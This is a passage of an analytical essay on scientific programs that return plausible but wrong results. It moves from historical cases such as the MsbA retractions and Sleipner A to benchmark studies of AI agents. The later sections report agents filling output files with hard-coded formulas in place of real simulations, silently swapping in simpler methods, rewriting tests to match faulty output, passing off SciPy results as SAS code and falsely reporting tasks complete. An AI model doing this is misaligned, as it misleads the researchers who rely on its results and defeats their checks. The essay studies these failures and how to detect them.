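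In September 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich, published a higher-resolution structure of a related pump, Sav1866, that was incompatible with Chang's structure of MsbA. Chang's group then found the fault and retracted five papers, the oldest published five years earlier.

Some evidence against the structure existed earlier. *A Scientist's Nightmare*, Greg Miller's 2006 news report in *Science*, describes a biochemist who had struggled to publish experiments that contradicted it. Reviewers had apparently treated the published structure as the standard and doubted the experiments.

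### Two groups and one model of cold water

Water can remain liquid well below its freezing point if no ice crystals start to form. Some physicists think very cold water can exist as two liquids, one denser than the other. Experiments in this range are difficult because the water freezes almost at once, so the argument relied heavily on simulations.

David Limmer and David Chandler, at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the *Journal of Chemical Physics* in 2011 that the less dense liquid in earlier simulations was really water starting to freeze. Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton disagreed, reporting in *Nature* in 2014 that both the denser and the less dense liquid appeared in simulations of ST2, an established model of the water molecule. They got this result with six different sampling methods.

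Both groups presented their results as a free-energy surface, a kind of map on which each valley marks a state the water can settle into. Princeton's map had two valleys for liquid water, and Berkeley's had one. The two maps looked equally sensible, and expert judgement couldn't settle which was right, because the experts disagreed about how many valleys to expect.

The Berkeley program used hybrid Monte Carlo, a method that alternates short bursts of simulated motion with a random decision to keep or discard the result. Before each burst, the program has to give the molecules new random velocities that follow a distribution fixed by the temperature. The Princeton group examined the program and found that the velocities it assigned didn't follow this distribution. In a 2018 comment in the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, Jeremy Palmer, Debenedetti and their co-authors reported that the corrected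 program gave two liquids, in agreement with their own results.

The dispute had lasted about seven years. Ashley Smart's *The War over Supercooled Water* (*Physics Today*, 2018) describes how long the Princeton group tried to obtain the other group's code. Until the Princeton group had that code, each group could only show that the results differed.

This case resembles method substitution, although the change was accidental. The paper named a standard method, but one step of the program did something else. That step would have been easy to test alone, because theory gives the exact distribution of velocities. Somebody could have compared a few thousand velocities from the program with that distribution, without knowing anything about cold water. The correction showed how the ST2 model behaves, but experiments still have to show whether real water behaves the same way.

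### A chemistry script on different operating systems

Chemists who isolate a new substance often have several candidate structures for it. To choose between them, they measure its chemical shifts, which describe how its atoms respond to a magnetic field, and compare them with the shifts calculated for each candidate. In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye, of the University of Minnesota, published a step-by-step guide to this method in *Nature Protocols*, with short Python programs that many other chemists adopted.

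A flexible molecule changes between several shapes, so one of the programs averages the shifts of those shapes, giving more weight to the ones with lower energy. It reads the energies from one set of files and the shifts from another, and pairs the files by their position in each list. The Python command that lists the files doesn't guarantee any order, so the two lists happened to match on some computers but not on others.

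For example, suppose a molecule has three shapes with shifts of 171, 174 and 178 and weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. The correct average is 172.3. If the program reads the shifts in the order 178, 171, 174 but keeps the weights in their original order, the average becomes 176.2. The program doesn't crash, and the wrong average looks as plausible as the right one because any weighted average must lie between 171 and 178. Chemists also expect calculated shifts to differ slightly from measured ones, so a moderate error looks like ordinary inaccuracy.

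Jayanti Bhandari Neupane, Philip Williams and colleagues at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa found the fault while studying substances from a cyanobacterium. They reported in *Organic Letters* in 2019, when the guide had been in use for five years, that the same input files gave different shifts on different operating systems. Windows 10 and an older version of macOS gave the expected results, while Ubuntu Linux and a newer version of macOS did not.

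Sorting both lists fixes the problem with one line of code for each. The fault also breaks a simple metamorphic relation, that renaming or reordering the files must not change the answer. A chemist who reran the script on one computer would never have seen the problem, because that computer would list the files in the same order each time.

The number of affected papers is unknown. News reports at the time said that more than a hundred might be affected because they cited the guide. Many of the chemists probably used computers that listed the files in the right order, and in other cases the error may have been too small to change which structure they chose.

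### The Sleipner A platform

In 1991 Norwegian Contractors was building the concrete base of Sleipner A, a gas platform for a North Sea site about 82 metres deep. The base was a cluster of hollow cells that would stand on the seabed and support the deck. On 23 August the builders were lowering it into a fjord near Stavanger to test it before fitting the deck when a cell wall failed. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and broke up. Nobody was killed, but the total economic loss was estimated at about 700 million dollars.

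The Norwegian research organisation SINTEF investigated the failure. The wall that failed bordered one of the small, roughly triangular spaces between cells. These spaces were open to the sea, so water pressed on their walls from one side while the neighbouring cells were mostly empty. This load creates shear, a force that acts to slide one part of the wall past the next and is greatest where the wall meets its supports. The designers had calculated the stresses by the finite element method, which divides a structure into blocks called elements and assumes a simple pattern of deformation within each. Near these spaces the elements were too coarse and some were badly shaped, so the calculation underestimated the shear stresses by 47% and the walls were too weak.

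The designers had reasons to trust their result. They had used NASTRAN, an established program, and the company had built a series of similar platforms that were standing safely in the North Sea. A coarse calculation can also be right about most of what an engineer looks at. For example, a strip of wall can be modeled as a beam fixed at both ends, with even pressure along its length, and divided into equal standard beam elements. The table shows the errors in three quantities when the engineer reads the forces from the calculated curve inside the elements.

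| Elements across the wall | Bending at the middle (deflection) | Bending moment at the supports | Shear at the supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | exact | 25% too low | 50% too low |
| 4 | exact | 6% too low | 25% too low |
| 8 | exact | 1.6% too low | 13% too low |
| 16 | exact | 0.4% too low | 6% too low |

The shape of the bent wall is right even with two elements, at least at the points where elements meet. The bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends the wall, improves quickly as the elements get smaller. The shear is a higher derivative of the same curve, and each derivative loses accuracy, so its error only halves when the number of elements doubles. An engineer who checked the deflection against a formula or a measurement would have found perfect agreement and learned nothing about the shear. (The real calculation used a more complicated model, so its errors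 don't follow this table.)

The shear in this example is easy to check by hand. The two supports have to carry the whole load, so each carries half. With four elements, the calculated shear at the supports accounts for only 75% of the load, so something is wrong. Repeating the calculation with smaller elements would also show the problem, because the shear would keep rising.

The investigators found that badly anchored steel reinforcement at the critical point also contributed to the accident. But a more careful finite element analysis afterward predicted that the wall would fail under the pressure of 62 metres of water, close to the roughly 65 metres at which it did fail. The error went unnoticed through design and several stages of construction, until the trial in the fjord put nearly the full load on the wall.

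Of the four cases, this one comes closest to people trusting a cruder method because of its output. The designers did use the finite element method they had chosen, but the coarse elements had the same effect as a cruder method, and the error was in the shear, the quantity that mattered most. *The Failure of an Offshore Platform*, by Michael Collins and colleagues in *Concrete International* (1997), adds that engineers designed most of the replacement base by hand, with techniques from before the computer era. These techniques were simpler than the finite element method, but they gave the shear correctly.

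### What the known cases leave out

These cases came to light because a sharper crystal structure, a rival group's work, a second computer, or what happened at sea contradicted the original work. An error that nothing contradicts stays in the literature as an accepted result and is never retracted, so the known cases can't show how often scientific programs are wrong.

Known errors are also a misleading guide to which errors are common. Suppose that 20 papers in a field contain a gross error and another 20 contain a quiet substitution that shifts the result by a few per cent. If people discover half of the gross errors and one in 20 of the substitutions, the record will contain ten gross errors and one substitution. A historian would conclude that gross errors are ten times as common, although the two are equally common. The real proportions are unknown, but a slightly wrong result is less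 likely to conflict with anything that would reveal the error.

The delays are biased in the same way. Errors took five years to discover in the protein structures, seven in the water simulations and five in the chemistry script, but these figures leave out errors that nobody has discovered. The typical error probably lasts longer than they suggest.

The cases also cannot show how well a check works. The crystallographers' comparison of model and data failed in Chang's case, but it has presumably stopped other wrong structures before publication, and those successes are seldom recorded either. Measuring how often a check works would require knowing how many errors it stopped as well as how many it missed.

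To estimate how often scientific programs are wrong, researchers would have to pick programs without regard to whether anyone doubts them, and examine them all. Hatton's comparison of seismic packages came closer to this than any of the four cases, because his nine companies took part before anyone knew whose results would differ. But he could measure only how much the results disagreed, not how many of the nine were wrong.

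## Plausible wrong results from AI agents doing scientific computing

Unlike most researchers, people who build benchmarks for AI agents know the right answers, because they work them out first. They can therefore count how often an AI agent delivers a finished-looking result that is wrong. (An agent is a language model that can write files, run programs and react to the output, often for hours without human help.)

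For *PRBench*, published in March 2026, experts from the School of Physics at Peking University chose 30 papers from 11 areas of physics whose main results come from computation. They reproduced each paper's results and saved the numbers behind the figures. Each agent received the paper and a task description, but not the experts' code or numbers. It had to write and run the programs and submit its own numbers as data files. Each agent attempted each paper three times, and a second AI agent graded the work against the experts' version and a scoring guide.

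| Agent | Understanding the method | Code | Data accuracy | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.0% | 43.0% | 21.0% | 34.0% |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.0% | 36.0% | 16.0% | 28.5% |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.5 | 61.9% | 22.0% | 11.4% | 20.6% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.2% | 19.3% | 8.9% | 18.5% |
| OpenCode with MiniMax 2.7 | 55.6% | 16.3% | 10.0% | 18.0% |
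| OpenCode with GLM-5 | 50.5% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 17.9% |

Data accuracy makes up 60% of the overall score and code 30%. Understanding the method and delivering everything the task asked for count 5% each, and the best agent scored 92% on the last of these. The researchers counted a paper as reproduced only if an agent scored above 90% on all four measures, and no agent did so for any paper.

The agents were much better at describing a calculation than at doing it, which is a problem for anyone who judges the work by the agent's summary. In a task on lasers that strip electrons from atoms, one agent described the equations correctly but reversed a condition in the code, so the simulation left out the main ways electrons escape. Errors like this often produced no error message.

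GPT-5.3-Codex is several generations older than GPT-6 Astra, a model in the September 2026 results below, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. The individual cases still show how a wrong result can look right.

### A nucleus in a fixed potential

One task asked for a calculation of atomic nuclei by the Skyrme–Hartree–Fock method, in which each proton or neutron moves in an average field that all the others produce. Because the field and the particles' positions depend on each other, the program starts from a guess, solves for the particles' wave functions, recalculates the field from them, and repeats until the field stops changing. The equations also include spin–orbit coupling, which shifts a particle's energy according to how its spin lines up with its orbit, and an effective mass that depends on the particle's state.

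The agent wrote a simpler program, which solved the Schrödinger equation for single particles in a fixed potential. The program's total binding energies and nuclear radii were reasonably accurate. Its single-particle energies, the energies of the levels that protons and neutrons occupy, were off by 6 to 14 MeV, while the benchmark allowed only 0.5 MeV. For comparison, pulling a typical nucleus apart takes about 8 MeV per particle.

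A fixed potential is a respectable method that textbooks use to introduce the shell structure of nuclei. It also gives good values for binding energy and radius, the quantities a physicist would probably check first. Binding energy per particle varies little across most nuclei, and the radius grows roughly as the cube root of the number of particles. The liquid-drop formula, which treats a nucleus as a charged droplet and contains no wave functions, gives the binding energy of lead-208 to within about 1% of the measured 1,636 MeV. Comparing binding energies and radii with measurements therefore can't distinguish the full method from much cruder ones.

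The single-particle energies depend directly on the terms that the agent left out. The experts had calculated these energies with the requested method, so the benchmark exposed the substitution. *PRBench* describes failures of this kind as common but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how often agents substitute a method.

### Figures that didn't come from the simulation

Another task involved chains of interacting quantum particles. If each particle can be in two states, a full description of 20 particles needs about a million numbers, and a description of 40 needs about a trillion. The density matrix renormalisation group (DMRG) method avoids this growth by building the chain piece by piece and keeping only the states that matter most. After this warm-up, the program sweeps back and forth along the chain to improve its choice of states.

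One agent's program appeared to have all of these parts, but the sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that produced the figures calculated the points from exponential decay formulas with hard-coded constants, without using the simulation. The results differed from the experts' by orders of magnitude in several figures.

Exponential decay is a sensible guess, because in many such chains an effect at one end fades exponentially with distance. But a large error in the decay rate is easy to miss, because the correct and incorrect curves are both straight lines on a logarithmic plot. If the true effect falls by a factor of *e* every six particles and the formula uses three, the value 30 particles away is about 150 times too small.

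*PRBench* describes a similar sequence in several tasks. An agent writes plausible simulation code that crashes, fails to converge or runs too slowly. The agent then fills the output files with simplified formulas, fixed values or hand-fitted curves instead of finding the cause. The instructions explicitly forbade hard-coded output.

In the chain task, agents also often replaced DMRG with exact diagonalisation, which keeps every state. This is a valid method and is more accurate than DMRG for short chains. A tester who compared the two on ten particles would find excellent agreement. But the program would soon run out of memory on longer chains, which are the reason for using DMRG.

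### Right settings and wrong numbers

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source system that coordinates several AI agents for astrophysics research. Fourteen of their tasks required CAMB, a standard program that predicts the statistics of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Rawat and Flek read the physical settings from the agent's code and separately compared its output curve with a reference. This let them distinguish runs with the wrong settings from runs with suitable settings but wrong numbers.

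Each version of the system ran each task ten times. When CMBAgent had no access to CAMB's documentation, 38% of runs produced no valid output file. About 47% of all runs, or roughly three-quarters of those that produced a valid file, had mostly correct settings but wrong numbers. With the documentation, the average final score rose from 0.15 to 0.85.

The model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The scoring was also lenient. A curve counted as correct if a combined measure of its closeness to the reference reached 0.5 out of 1. If a curve's mean equals its standard deviation and its range is four standard deviations, the published formula would give it about 0.87 when every value is 30% too high, and about 0.56, still a pass, when every value is double the correct value. The 47% therefore leaves out most errors of the size that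 a substituted method would usually cause.

Even with documentation, the system scored only 0.09 on one task. Most runs had left out an option called raw_cl. Without it, CAMB multiplies each value of the spectrum by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, where ℓ is larger for finer detail on the sky. This factor is about 100,000 at ℓ = 800. Cosmologists usually plot the spectrum with this factor included, so the wrong curve would have a familiar shape.

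Reading the program would hardly help someone who didn't know CAMB's defaults and what the task required, because every line is valid and the mistake is a missing option. Numerical libraries also have default methods. SciPy's solve_ivp, a common routine for differential equations, uses a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method with a relative tolerance of 0.001 unless the programmer specifies otherwise. The method does not appear in a program that passes solve_ivp only an equation, a time span and a starting value.

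Running the agent again wouldn't have helped much either. Most of the runs made the same omission, so their outputs would have matched, like those of the students who all compared cosines instead of angles.

Differences in convention can cause similar errors. In one *PRBench* task, the original paper described quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, by their mass. The agent instead used κ, a quantity common in modern software, and later misread the paper's *k*, which stood for something else, as κ. The program mixed the two conventions and gave wrong results.

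A difference in convention may affect every result by the same factor. Physicists can state the size of a nucleus as the root-mean-square distance of its matter from the centre, or as the radius of a uniform sphere with the same root-mean-square distance. The second number is always 29% larger. If a program returned it when the researcher expected the first, all her radii would be too large by that factor, but they would still lie on a smooth curve and grow as the cube root of the number of particles.

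### Data that fit many answers

Rawat and Flek also had CMBAgent attempt each of four research problems five times, using a longer workflow in which it plans the work, criticises intermediate results and retries failed steps. CMBAgent did not warn about the faults in its results in any completed run, though in one it noted that a plot had elongated contours.

One problem was to estimate the mass of dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 from the orbital speeds of its stars and gas at different distances from the centre. Estimates from five runs ranged from 10^10.0 to 10^12.9 solar masses, a factor of about 800. None came close to the published value of 10^11.97. Three runs also returned dark matter concentrations that Rawat and Flek judged unphysical.

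A wrong answer to this problem can fit the data well. In the standard model of a dark matter halo, the orbital speeds near the centre depend mainly on the product of the halo's characteristic density and characteristic radius. A halo with twice the radius and half the density therefore has almost the same speeds there but several times the total mass, and both fitted curves may look good when plotted against the measured points. This ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole spread between runs, because a correct program would return the same wide range of possible masses every time. Some runs probably contained other errors too.

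In another problem, CMBAgent had to estimate the proportion of dark energy in the universe by fitting the brightness and distance of exploding stars. All four completed runs did this well. They also reported the universe's present expansion rate, which these data cannot determine without an independent measurement of distance. Rawat and Flek say the reported rate only reflects the range the program allowed, from 50 to 90 km/s/Mpc. The midpoint of that range, 70, is close to accepted measurements, so an estimate near it would look like a real result.

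Rawat and Flek also say that the agent added the expansion rate to the problem without permission. But the prompt in their appendix specifies a fit with two free parameters, one of which is the expansion rate. So the agent followed the request, and the fair criticism is that it didn't warn the user.

Only one run completed the problem on galaxies that bend the light of more distant ones. It overestimated the speeds of their stars by about 5%, and the ratio of estimated to observed speeds was about four standard errors above the published value. A user without a published value for comparison would have little reason to question a 5% difference.

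### The right shape with the wrong total

*COLLIDER-BENCH* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on ten tasks from the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists search for hypothetical particles by counting collisions with certain features. For each task, the agent had to simulate the signal that one such particle would produce, apply the published rules for selecting collisions, and predict how many of the selected collisions would fall into each bin of a histogram.

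Faroughy and colleagues measured error as the distance between the predicted and published histograms, relative to the size of the published one, so 0 is a perfect match. A physicist who supervised Claude Opus 4.7 as it wrote the code achieved an error of 0.33 or less on every task. Working alone, GPT-5.5 had an average error of 0.33 or less on three of the ten tasks, and Opus 4.7 did on two.

They also rescaled each histogram to the same total and compared only the shapes. The table gives average errors on three of the tasks, which are named after the hypothetical particles' decays.

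| Task | Opus 4.7, shape only | Opus 4.7, actual counts | GPT-5.5, shape only | GPT-5.5, actual counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TChiWg | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| T5Wg, high energy | 0.07 | 1.43 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| T6gg, low energy | 0.04 | 11.3 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

On the last task, Opus 4.7 reproduced the shape of the histogram almost exactly but predicted roughly twelve times too many collisions on average. This is possible because the program calculates each bin as

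(number of signal events produced) × (fraction that pass the selection and land in this bin).

The number of events expected in each bin of a histogram is the total number of events multiplied by the fraction that falls in that bin. The total depends on the amount of data recorded and the rate at which theory predicts the particle will appear. Suppose the fractions for three bins are 10%, 5% and 2%. If the correct total is 200, the bins hold 20, 10 and 4 events. If an AI agent looks up the rate for the wrong process and gets a total of 2,400, they hold 240, 120 and 48. Plotting software adjusts the axis automatically, so the two histograms would look identical except for the numbers beside the axis.

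The agents made several mistakes of this type with the tool that calculates production rates. They used the wrong process or mass, mixed conventions, or failed to carry the calculated rate through to the histogram. In the supervised runs, the AI model also wrote most of the code, while the physicist checked whether results were physically reasonable and decided on rates, conventions and definitions.

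### Results with newer models

*OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested AI agents on 146 tasks that require scientific software, such as programs for analysing tissue samples or simulating fluids. The models tested included some of the newest available in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest average score, 73.7%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 57.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 57.4%. Scores varied widely by subject. In chemistry the best model scored about 44%, whereas in statistics the models scored between about 66% and 97%.

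Most failures were easy to see. Of the 1,530 runs the researchers examined in detail, 402 received full marks, 667 produced no usable answer file, usually because the agent ran out of steps or time, and 400 produced a well-formed file with the wrong contents. But the missing files came mainly from weaker models. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol gave no answer in 1% to 25% of their runs, compared with 60% to 78% for the five weakest models on this measure. As agents get better at finishing tasks, a larger share of their remaining failures will probably be files that look complete but are wrong.

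In one example, agents had to align a radar image with an optical image of the same area. The usual approach is to mark the same landmarks in both images and calculate the transformation that matches them. Claude Fable 5.1 marked four landmarks and reported an average error of about 2.8 pixels, but the average error at 104 independent points was 216 pixels.

The small error was real, but it measured only how well the transformation fitted the four landmarks used to calculate it. A common type of transformation, which can shift, rotate, stretch and skew an image, has six adjustable numbers, and four landmarks supply only eight coordinates to fit. It will therefore closely fit almost any four landmarks placed with moderate care. The distortion in these images varied from place to place, so a close fit at a few landmarks was weak evidence of a close fit elsewhere.

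### Why the output gives no sign

Agents remove the most visible errors first. An agent runs its code, reads any error message and tries again, so a program that crashes rarely reaches the user. Programs that finish with wrong numbers produce no error message. As a hypothetical example, suppose that out of 100 first drafts, 50 are correct, 30 crash and 20 finish with wrong numbers. The agent repairs 20 of the crashing programs properly and gets the other ten to run by switching to a simpler method that gives wrong results. The user now receives 70 correct programs, up from 50, but also 30 that are wrong without any sign of it, up from 20. The *PRBench* cases in which agents replaced failing simulations with formulas follow this pattern.

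The agent often switches to a standard method. The fixed potential and exact diagonalisation both have long histories in physics, and their output has the right general form, like that of the upwind scheme and Euler's method in the earlier examples.

Training probably makes agents' wrong results look more plausible. According to *PRBench*, agents tend to fill gaps in a paper's description with the most common choices from their training data, even when these don't suit the paper. Readers have also seen these choices many times, so the results are unlikely to surprise them.

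The files also have the expected form. A benchmark may require a table with certain columns and a row for each data point, and an agent can produce this without doing the calculation. In the September tests, 84 runs left only a placeholder, such as a table with a header and no answers. The DMRG agent's files were more convincing because they had the right structure and contained numbers.

The results that are easiest to check are often the least sensitive to the method. In many quantum calculations, this is because the true wave function is the one with the lowest energy, so a small error in the wave function barely changes the energy. Consider a particle held by a spring, with units chosen so that its lowest possible energy is 0.5. If a program makes the particle's wave function 10% too wide, the calculated energy is 0.509, only 1.8% too high, but the average squared distance from the centre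 is 21% too large. The energy is often the best-known number, but comparing it is the check least likely to show that the wave function is wrong.

Other easy checks can miss errors for different reasons. The shape of a collider histogram doesn't depend on the production rate. The error at the landmarks is small because the agent chose the transformation to make it small. In each case, a more sensitive quantity was available, such as the single-particle energies, the total count or the error at new points, but somebody had to know which quantity to check and what value to expect.

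### Substitution, error and fabrication

These cases differ in where the numbers came from, and therefore in what would reveal the problem.

| Type | Where the numbers came from | Example | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution | A working calculation that used a different method | Nuclei in a fixed potential | Reading the code, or checking a quantity that depends on the missing terms |
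| Error | The intended method with a mistake in it | Collider histogram with the wrong production rate | An independent calculation or a known total |
| Fabrication | Something other than the calculation they claim to come from | Curves from the decay formulas in the DMRG task | Tracing the submitted numbers back to the script that wrote them |

Faroughy and colleagues tried to detect fabrication directly. For each of 364 runs, they had another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the agent's files and extracts from its action log and judge where the submitted numbers came from. It classified 87% of the runs as genuine simulation and analysis, 6% as having no valid result and 6% as fabricated. Most of the fabricated runs came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and a few came from DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4-mini. In some, the agent submitted a list of numbers written into the code as a fallback.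 In others, it drew random numbers from a made-up distribution instead of simulating collisions.

These percentages come from an AI model's judgement of partial records, so they are approximate. A run judged genuine can still be badly wrong, because the judge assessed only where the numbers came from. In one such run, Opus 4.7 found that its simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible and corrected the code. The corrected simulation didn't finish in time, so the submitted numbers came from the faulty one.

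The boundaries between the types aren't always clear. In a further test, Faroughy and colleagues disabled the program that simulates how the detector responds to particles, and GPT-5.5 wrote its own simplified version without being asked. It scored about as well as before on several tasks but clearly worse on a group of harder ones. This was a substitution, and a reasonable one when the proper tool is missing. Replacing the whole simulation with a made-up distribution takes the same kind of shortcut much further, and the judge counted that as fabrication.

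The DMRG program had two of these faults. Its figures did not use the simulation, which is fabrication. Its sweeping stage did not sweep, which could have been a mistake or a deliberate simplification. *PRBench* suggests that during long tasks, agents gradually lose track of their original instructions, including the ban on hard-coded output. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it against others.

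The agent's intention can't be inferred from the output, and usually not from the code. The fixed-potential program would be the same whether the agent misunderstood the task, decided that the full method would take too long, or tried to produce something that would pass. Even the agent's own account may not show what it intended. In a September task that required marking a sound recording, MiniMax M3 clicked the wrong icon and opened a code editor. For 27 steps the screen showed the editor, while the model described labelling the recording and saving the file. It then reported that the task was complete. The report was false, but the model may have misread the screen.

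Whether the agent disclosed the change usually matters more to the person using the result. Some statistics tasks in *OSWorld-Science* named SAS, a commercial statistics package, as the preferred tool but allowed R, a free one. Several agents wrote that they would use R because it was already installed and SAS would require uploading files. A reader could then decide whether the change mattered. In another run, the agent submitted a program that looked like SAS code but had calculated the numbers with SciPy. The automatic check accepted the program because it tested only the file's size.

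## Whether AI-written tests and reviews catch the error

Many AI agents test their code before they hand it over, so a user may assume that the agent has already caught its worst mistakes. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied what went wrong when the agent had missed them. They wrote 17 tasks for the finite element method, the technique used in the Sleipner A calculation. Some require a single step, such as updating the stress in a metal that has started to deform permanently, and others require a complete solver for a bending plate or a vibrating solid. Each task describes the mathematics in detail, and a program counts as correct only if its output agrees with a reference program's on every input in a fixed set.

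Fifteen models wrote programs and, separately, tests for these tasks, without running anything. A test succeeded if it accepted the reference program and rejected programs with deliberate faults. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest programming score, with correct programs in 87.1% of its attempts, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra scored about 82% on both. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper OpenAI model, wrote correct programs in only 54.1% of its attempts, but 74.3% of its tests succeeded.

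The gap was wider on some tasks. Given the supporting routines, Fable 5.1 wrote the plate-bending solver correctly in all five attempts, but none of its tests for that solver succeeded. Astra failed all five attempts to write the formulas for the Specht triangle, a type of plate element, but all its tests of those formulas succeeded, probably because a tester can check such formulas without being able to derive them.

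### How agents approved their own wrong programs

Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code. Hamdi and colleagues ran them in SimpleAgent, their own set-up, which only lets a model run Python and submit, and in OpenHands, an open-source framework with more tools. Of 1,020 runs, 677 ended with a correct program, 249 with a wrong one and 94 with none, mostly because the agent had used up its token budget. So about 27% of the submitted programs were wrong, although the agent had checked its code in some way in all 249 of those runs.

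To find out why the checks had failed, Hamdi and colleagues read more than 20 of the failed runs, defined six categories, and had three AI models sort all 249 runs into them. The three models agreed completely on 104 runs, and a fourth model decided the rest, so the shares below are approximate. A run can belong to several categories.

| What was wrong with the agent's checks | Share of the 249 runs |
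| --- | --- |
| They left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% |
| They tested only general properties that many wrong programs also have | 70.3% |
| They shared an error or unproven assumption with the program | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the program after testing and didn't test it again | 6.0% |
| They were too lenient to notice a serious numerical error | 4.4% |

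In one run of the most common kind, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a solver for a vibrating solid and tested it only on a unit cube aligned with the axes. The tests passed, but the solver failed on a mesh of distorted blocks.

A test on a cube misses many mistakes. Finite element programs usually calculate on a standard square or cube and convert the result to the real element's shape, using a small table of numbers (the Jacobian matrix) that records how the element is stretched and skewed. If a program swaps the rows and columns of this table, the mistake has no effect on a cube like the one in the test, because the table is the same either way. The mistake does affect a square element whose top edge has slid sideways by half its length. If the temperature rises by 1 per unit of distance to the right and doesn't change with height, the correct slopes are 1 and 0, but the faulty program calculates 0.75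 and 0.5.

On the same task, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, relied on checking that the stiffness matrix, which relates forces to displacements, was symmetric and that the solid responded correctly to being moved without being deformed. It treated these results as proof that its formulas were right, but its solver also failed on the distorted mesh. Such general checks can miss an error even in a single spring. The stiffness matrix of a spring with stiffness *k* has rows (*k*, −*k*) and (−*k*, *k*). Whatever the value of *k*, this matrix is symmetric, and moving both ends by the same distance produces no force. A program that makes every spring twice as stiff as it should be therefore passes both checks.

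These checks would also miss a substituted method. The vibration tasks specify the Newmark method, a family of time-stepping schemes, and the three-dimensional version uses central differences by default. Suppose a program instead used average acceleration, another common scheme in the family. For an object vibrating freely, with about 31 time steps per cycle, central differences make the vibration 0.17% too fast and average acceleration makes it 0.33% too slow. Neither scheme makes the vibration grow or die away, but after 100 cycles the two results are half a cycle apart, so one has the object at the top of its swing when the other has it at the bottom. The stiffness matrix is identical in both programs, so checking it cannot distinguish them. Hamdi and colleagues did not count substitutions, and their comparison with the reference would accept a substitute whose results stayed within the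 tolerance.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made the same error in its program and its tests. In a task on a metal that hardens as it deforms, it misinterpreted a material parameter and used that interpretation to work out the tests' expected results. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the benchmark's five checks. Such an error could arise with a hardening value, which may describe how fast stress rises with either permanent strain alone or total strain. For a steel with an elastic stiffness of 200,000 MPa and a hardening value of 20,000 MPa, stretching it 1% beyond its yield point adds 182 MPa of stress on the first reading and 200 MPa on the second. If the agent uses the wrong reading in both the program and the test, the two numbers match.

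In a similar task, Kimi K3 started with a test whose expected stress was correct. When the program's output didn't match, the agent replaced the expected stress with a calculation that reproduced the output. The other two kinds of failure were rarer, and GPT-5.6 Luna produced an example of each. In one run, its test allowed an error larger than the displacement being tested, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. In another, it changed its formula for permanent strain after the tests had passed, and the submitted version produced a negative total, which is impossible because that total can only grow. Of the 15 runs with untested changes, 14 came from SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission if the last piece of code had run without an error, even if that wasn't the code being submitted.

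Being able to run code usually helped, but not always. Luna solved one version of the vibrating solid problem in all five attempts without running anything. In OpenHands, where it could run code, it submitted a program every time, and all five were wrong.

### A separate agent as tester

Hamdi and colleagues then divided the work between two agents. A coder wrote the program, and a tester wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run a compiled copy of the program but couldn't read its source code or the coder's conversation. It sent the coder written feedback and the names of the failed tests, kept its tests for the next version, and alone decided when to submit.

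In one run, Fable 5.1 wrote a program to calculate how a rubber-like material deforms, and Astra tested it. Fable's first version matched an exact solution to about eleven decimal places, but only for a case in which every part of the material stretches equally. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After Fable corrected one formula, four still failed. Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same distance and found that a point in the interior didn't move with it. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed the benchmark and all 27 tests Astra had written by then. The test that exposed the wrong derivative checked a general property, the kind of check that had misled GLM-5.2. Such checks can reveal errors, but passing them is only weak evidence that a program is correct.

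Hamdi and colleagues measured reliability as the chance that an agent would get a task right in three attempts out of three, which they estimated from five attempts. If an agent solves a task in three of the five, the estimate is 10%, because only one of the ten possible sets of three attempts has no failures.

| Who wrote and checked the program | At least one of three attempts correct | All three correct |
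| --- | --- | --- |
| Astra as coder, Fable 5.1 as tester | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Fable 5.1 as coder, Astra as tester | 91.8% | 84.7% |
| Fable 5.1 alone, without running code | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 in SimpleAgent | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Astra alone, without running code | 93.5% | 68.8% |

The best pair beat the best single agent, Opus 5 in OpenHands, by about ten percentage points. But the researchers never ran Fable 5.1 or Astra as single agents, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from the separate tester and how much from letting two strong models run their code. They call this trial exploratory.

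The scores also depend on few runs. The best pair solved 15 of the 17 tasks in all five attempts, and one failure in any of those 15 would have lowered its score by 3.5 points. Its six wrong programs came from the other two tasks. Four were for the Specht triangle, and Fable 5.1 approved all four after they passed its own tests. Yet when the researchers had earlier scored Fable's tests for this task, every one accepted the reference and rejected the planted faults. Those faults were evidently easier to notice than the mistakes a capable coder made.

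The tester also had a long, exact description of the right calculation, which many scientists can't provide. Given such a description, the hydrologist's tester could work out one step of the decay problem by hand and require 0.9048 instead of backward Euler's 0.9091. If she had asked only for "a simulation of the spill", the tester would have had no reason to prefer either number.

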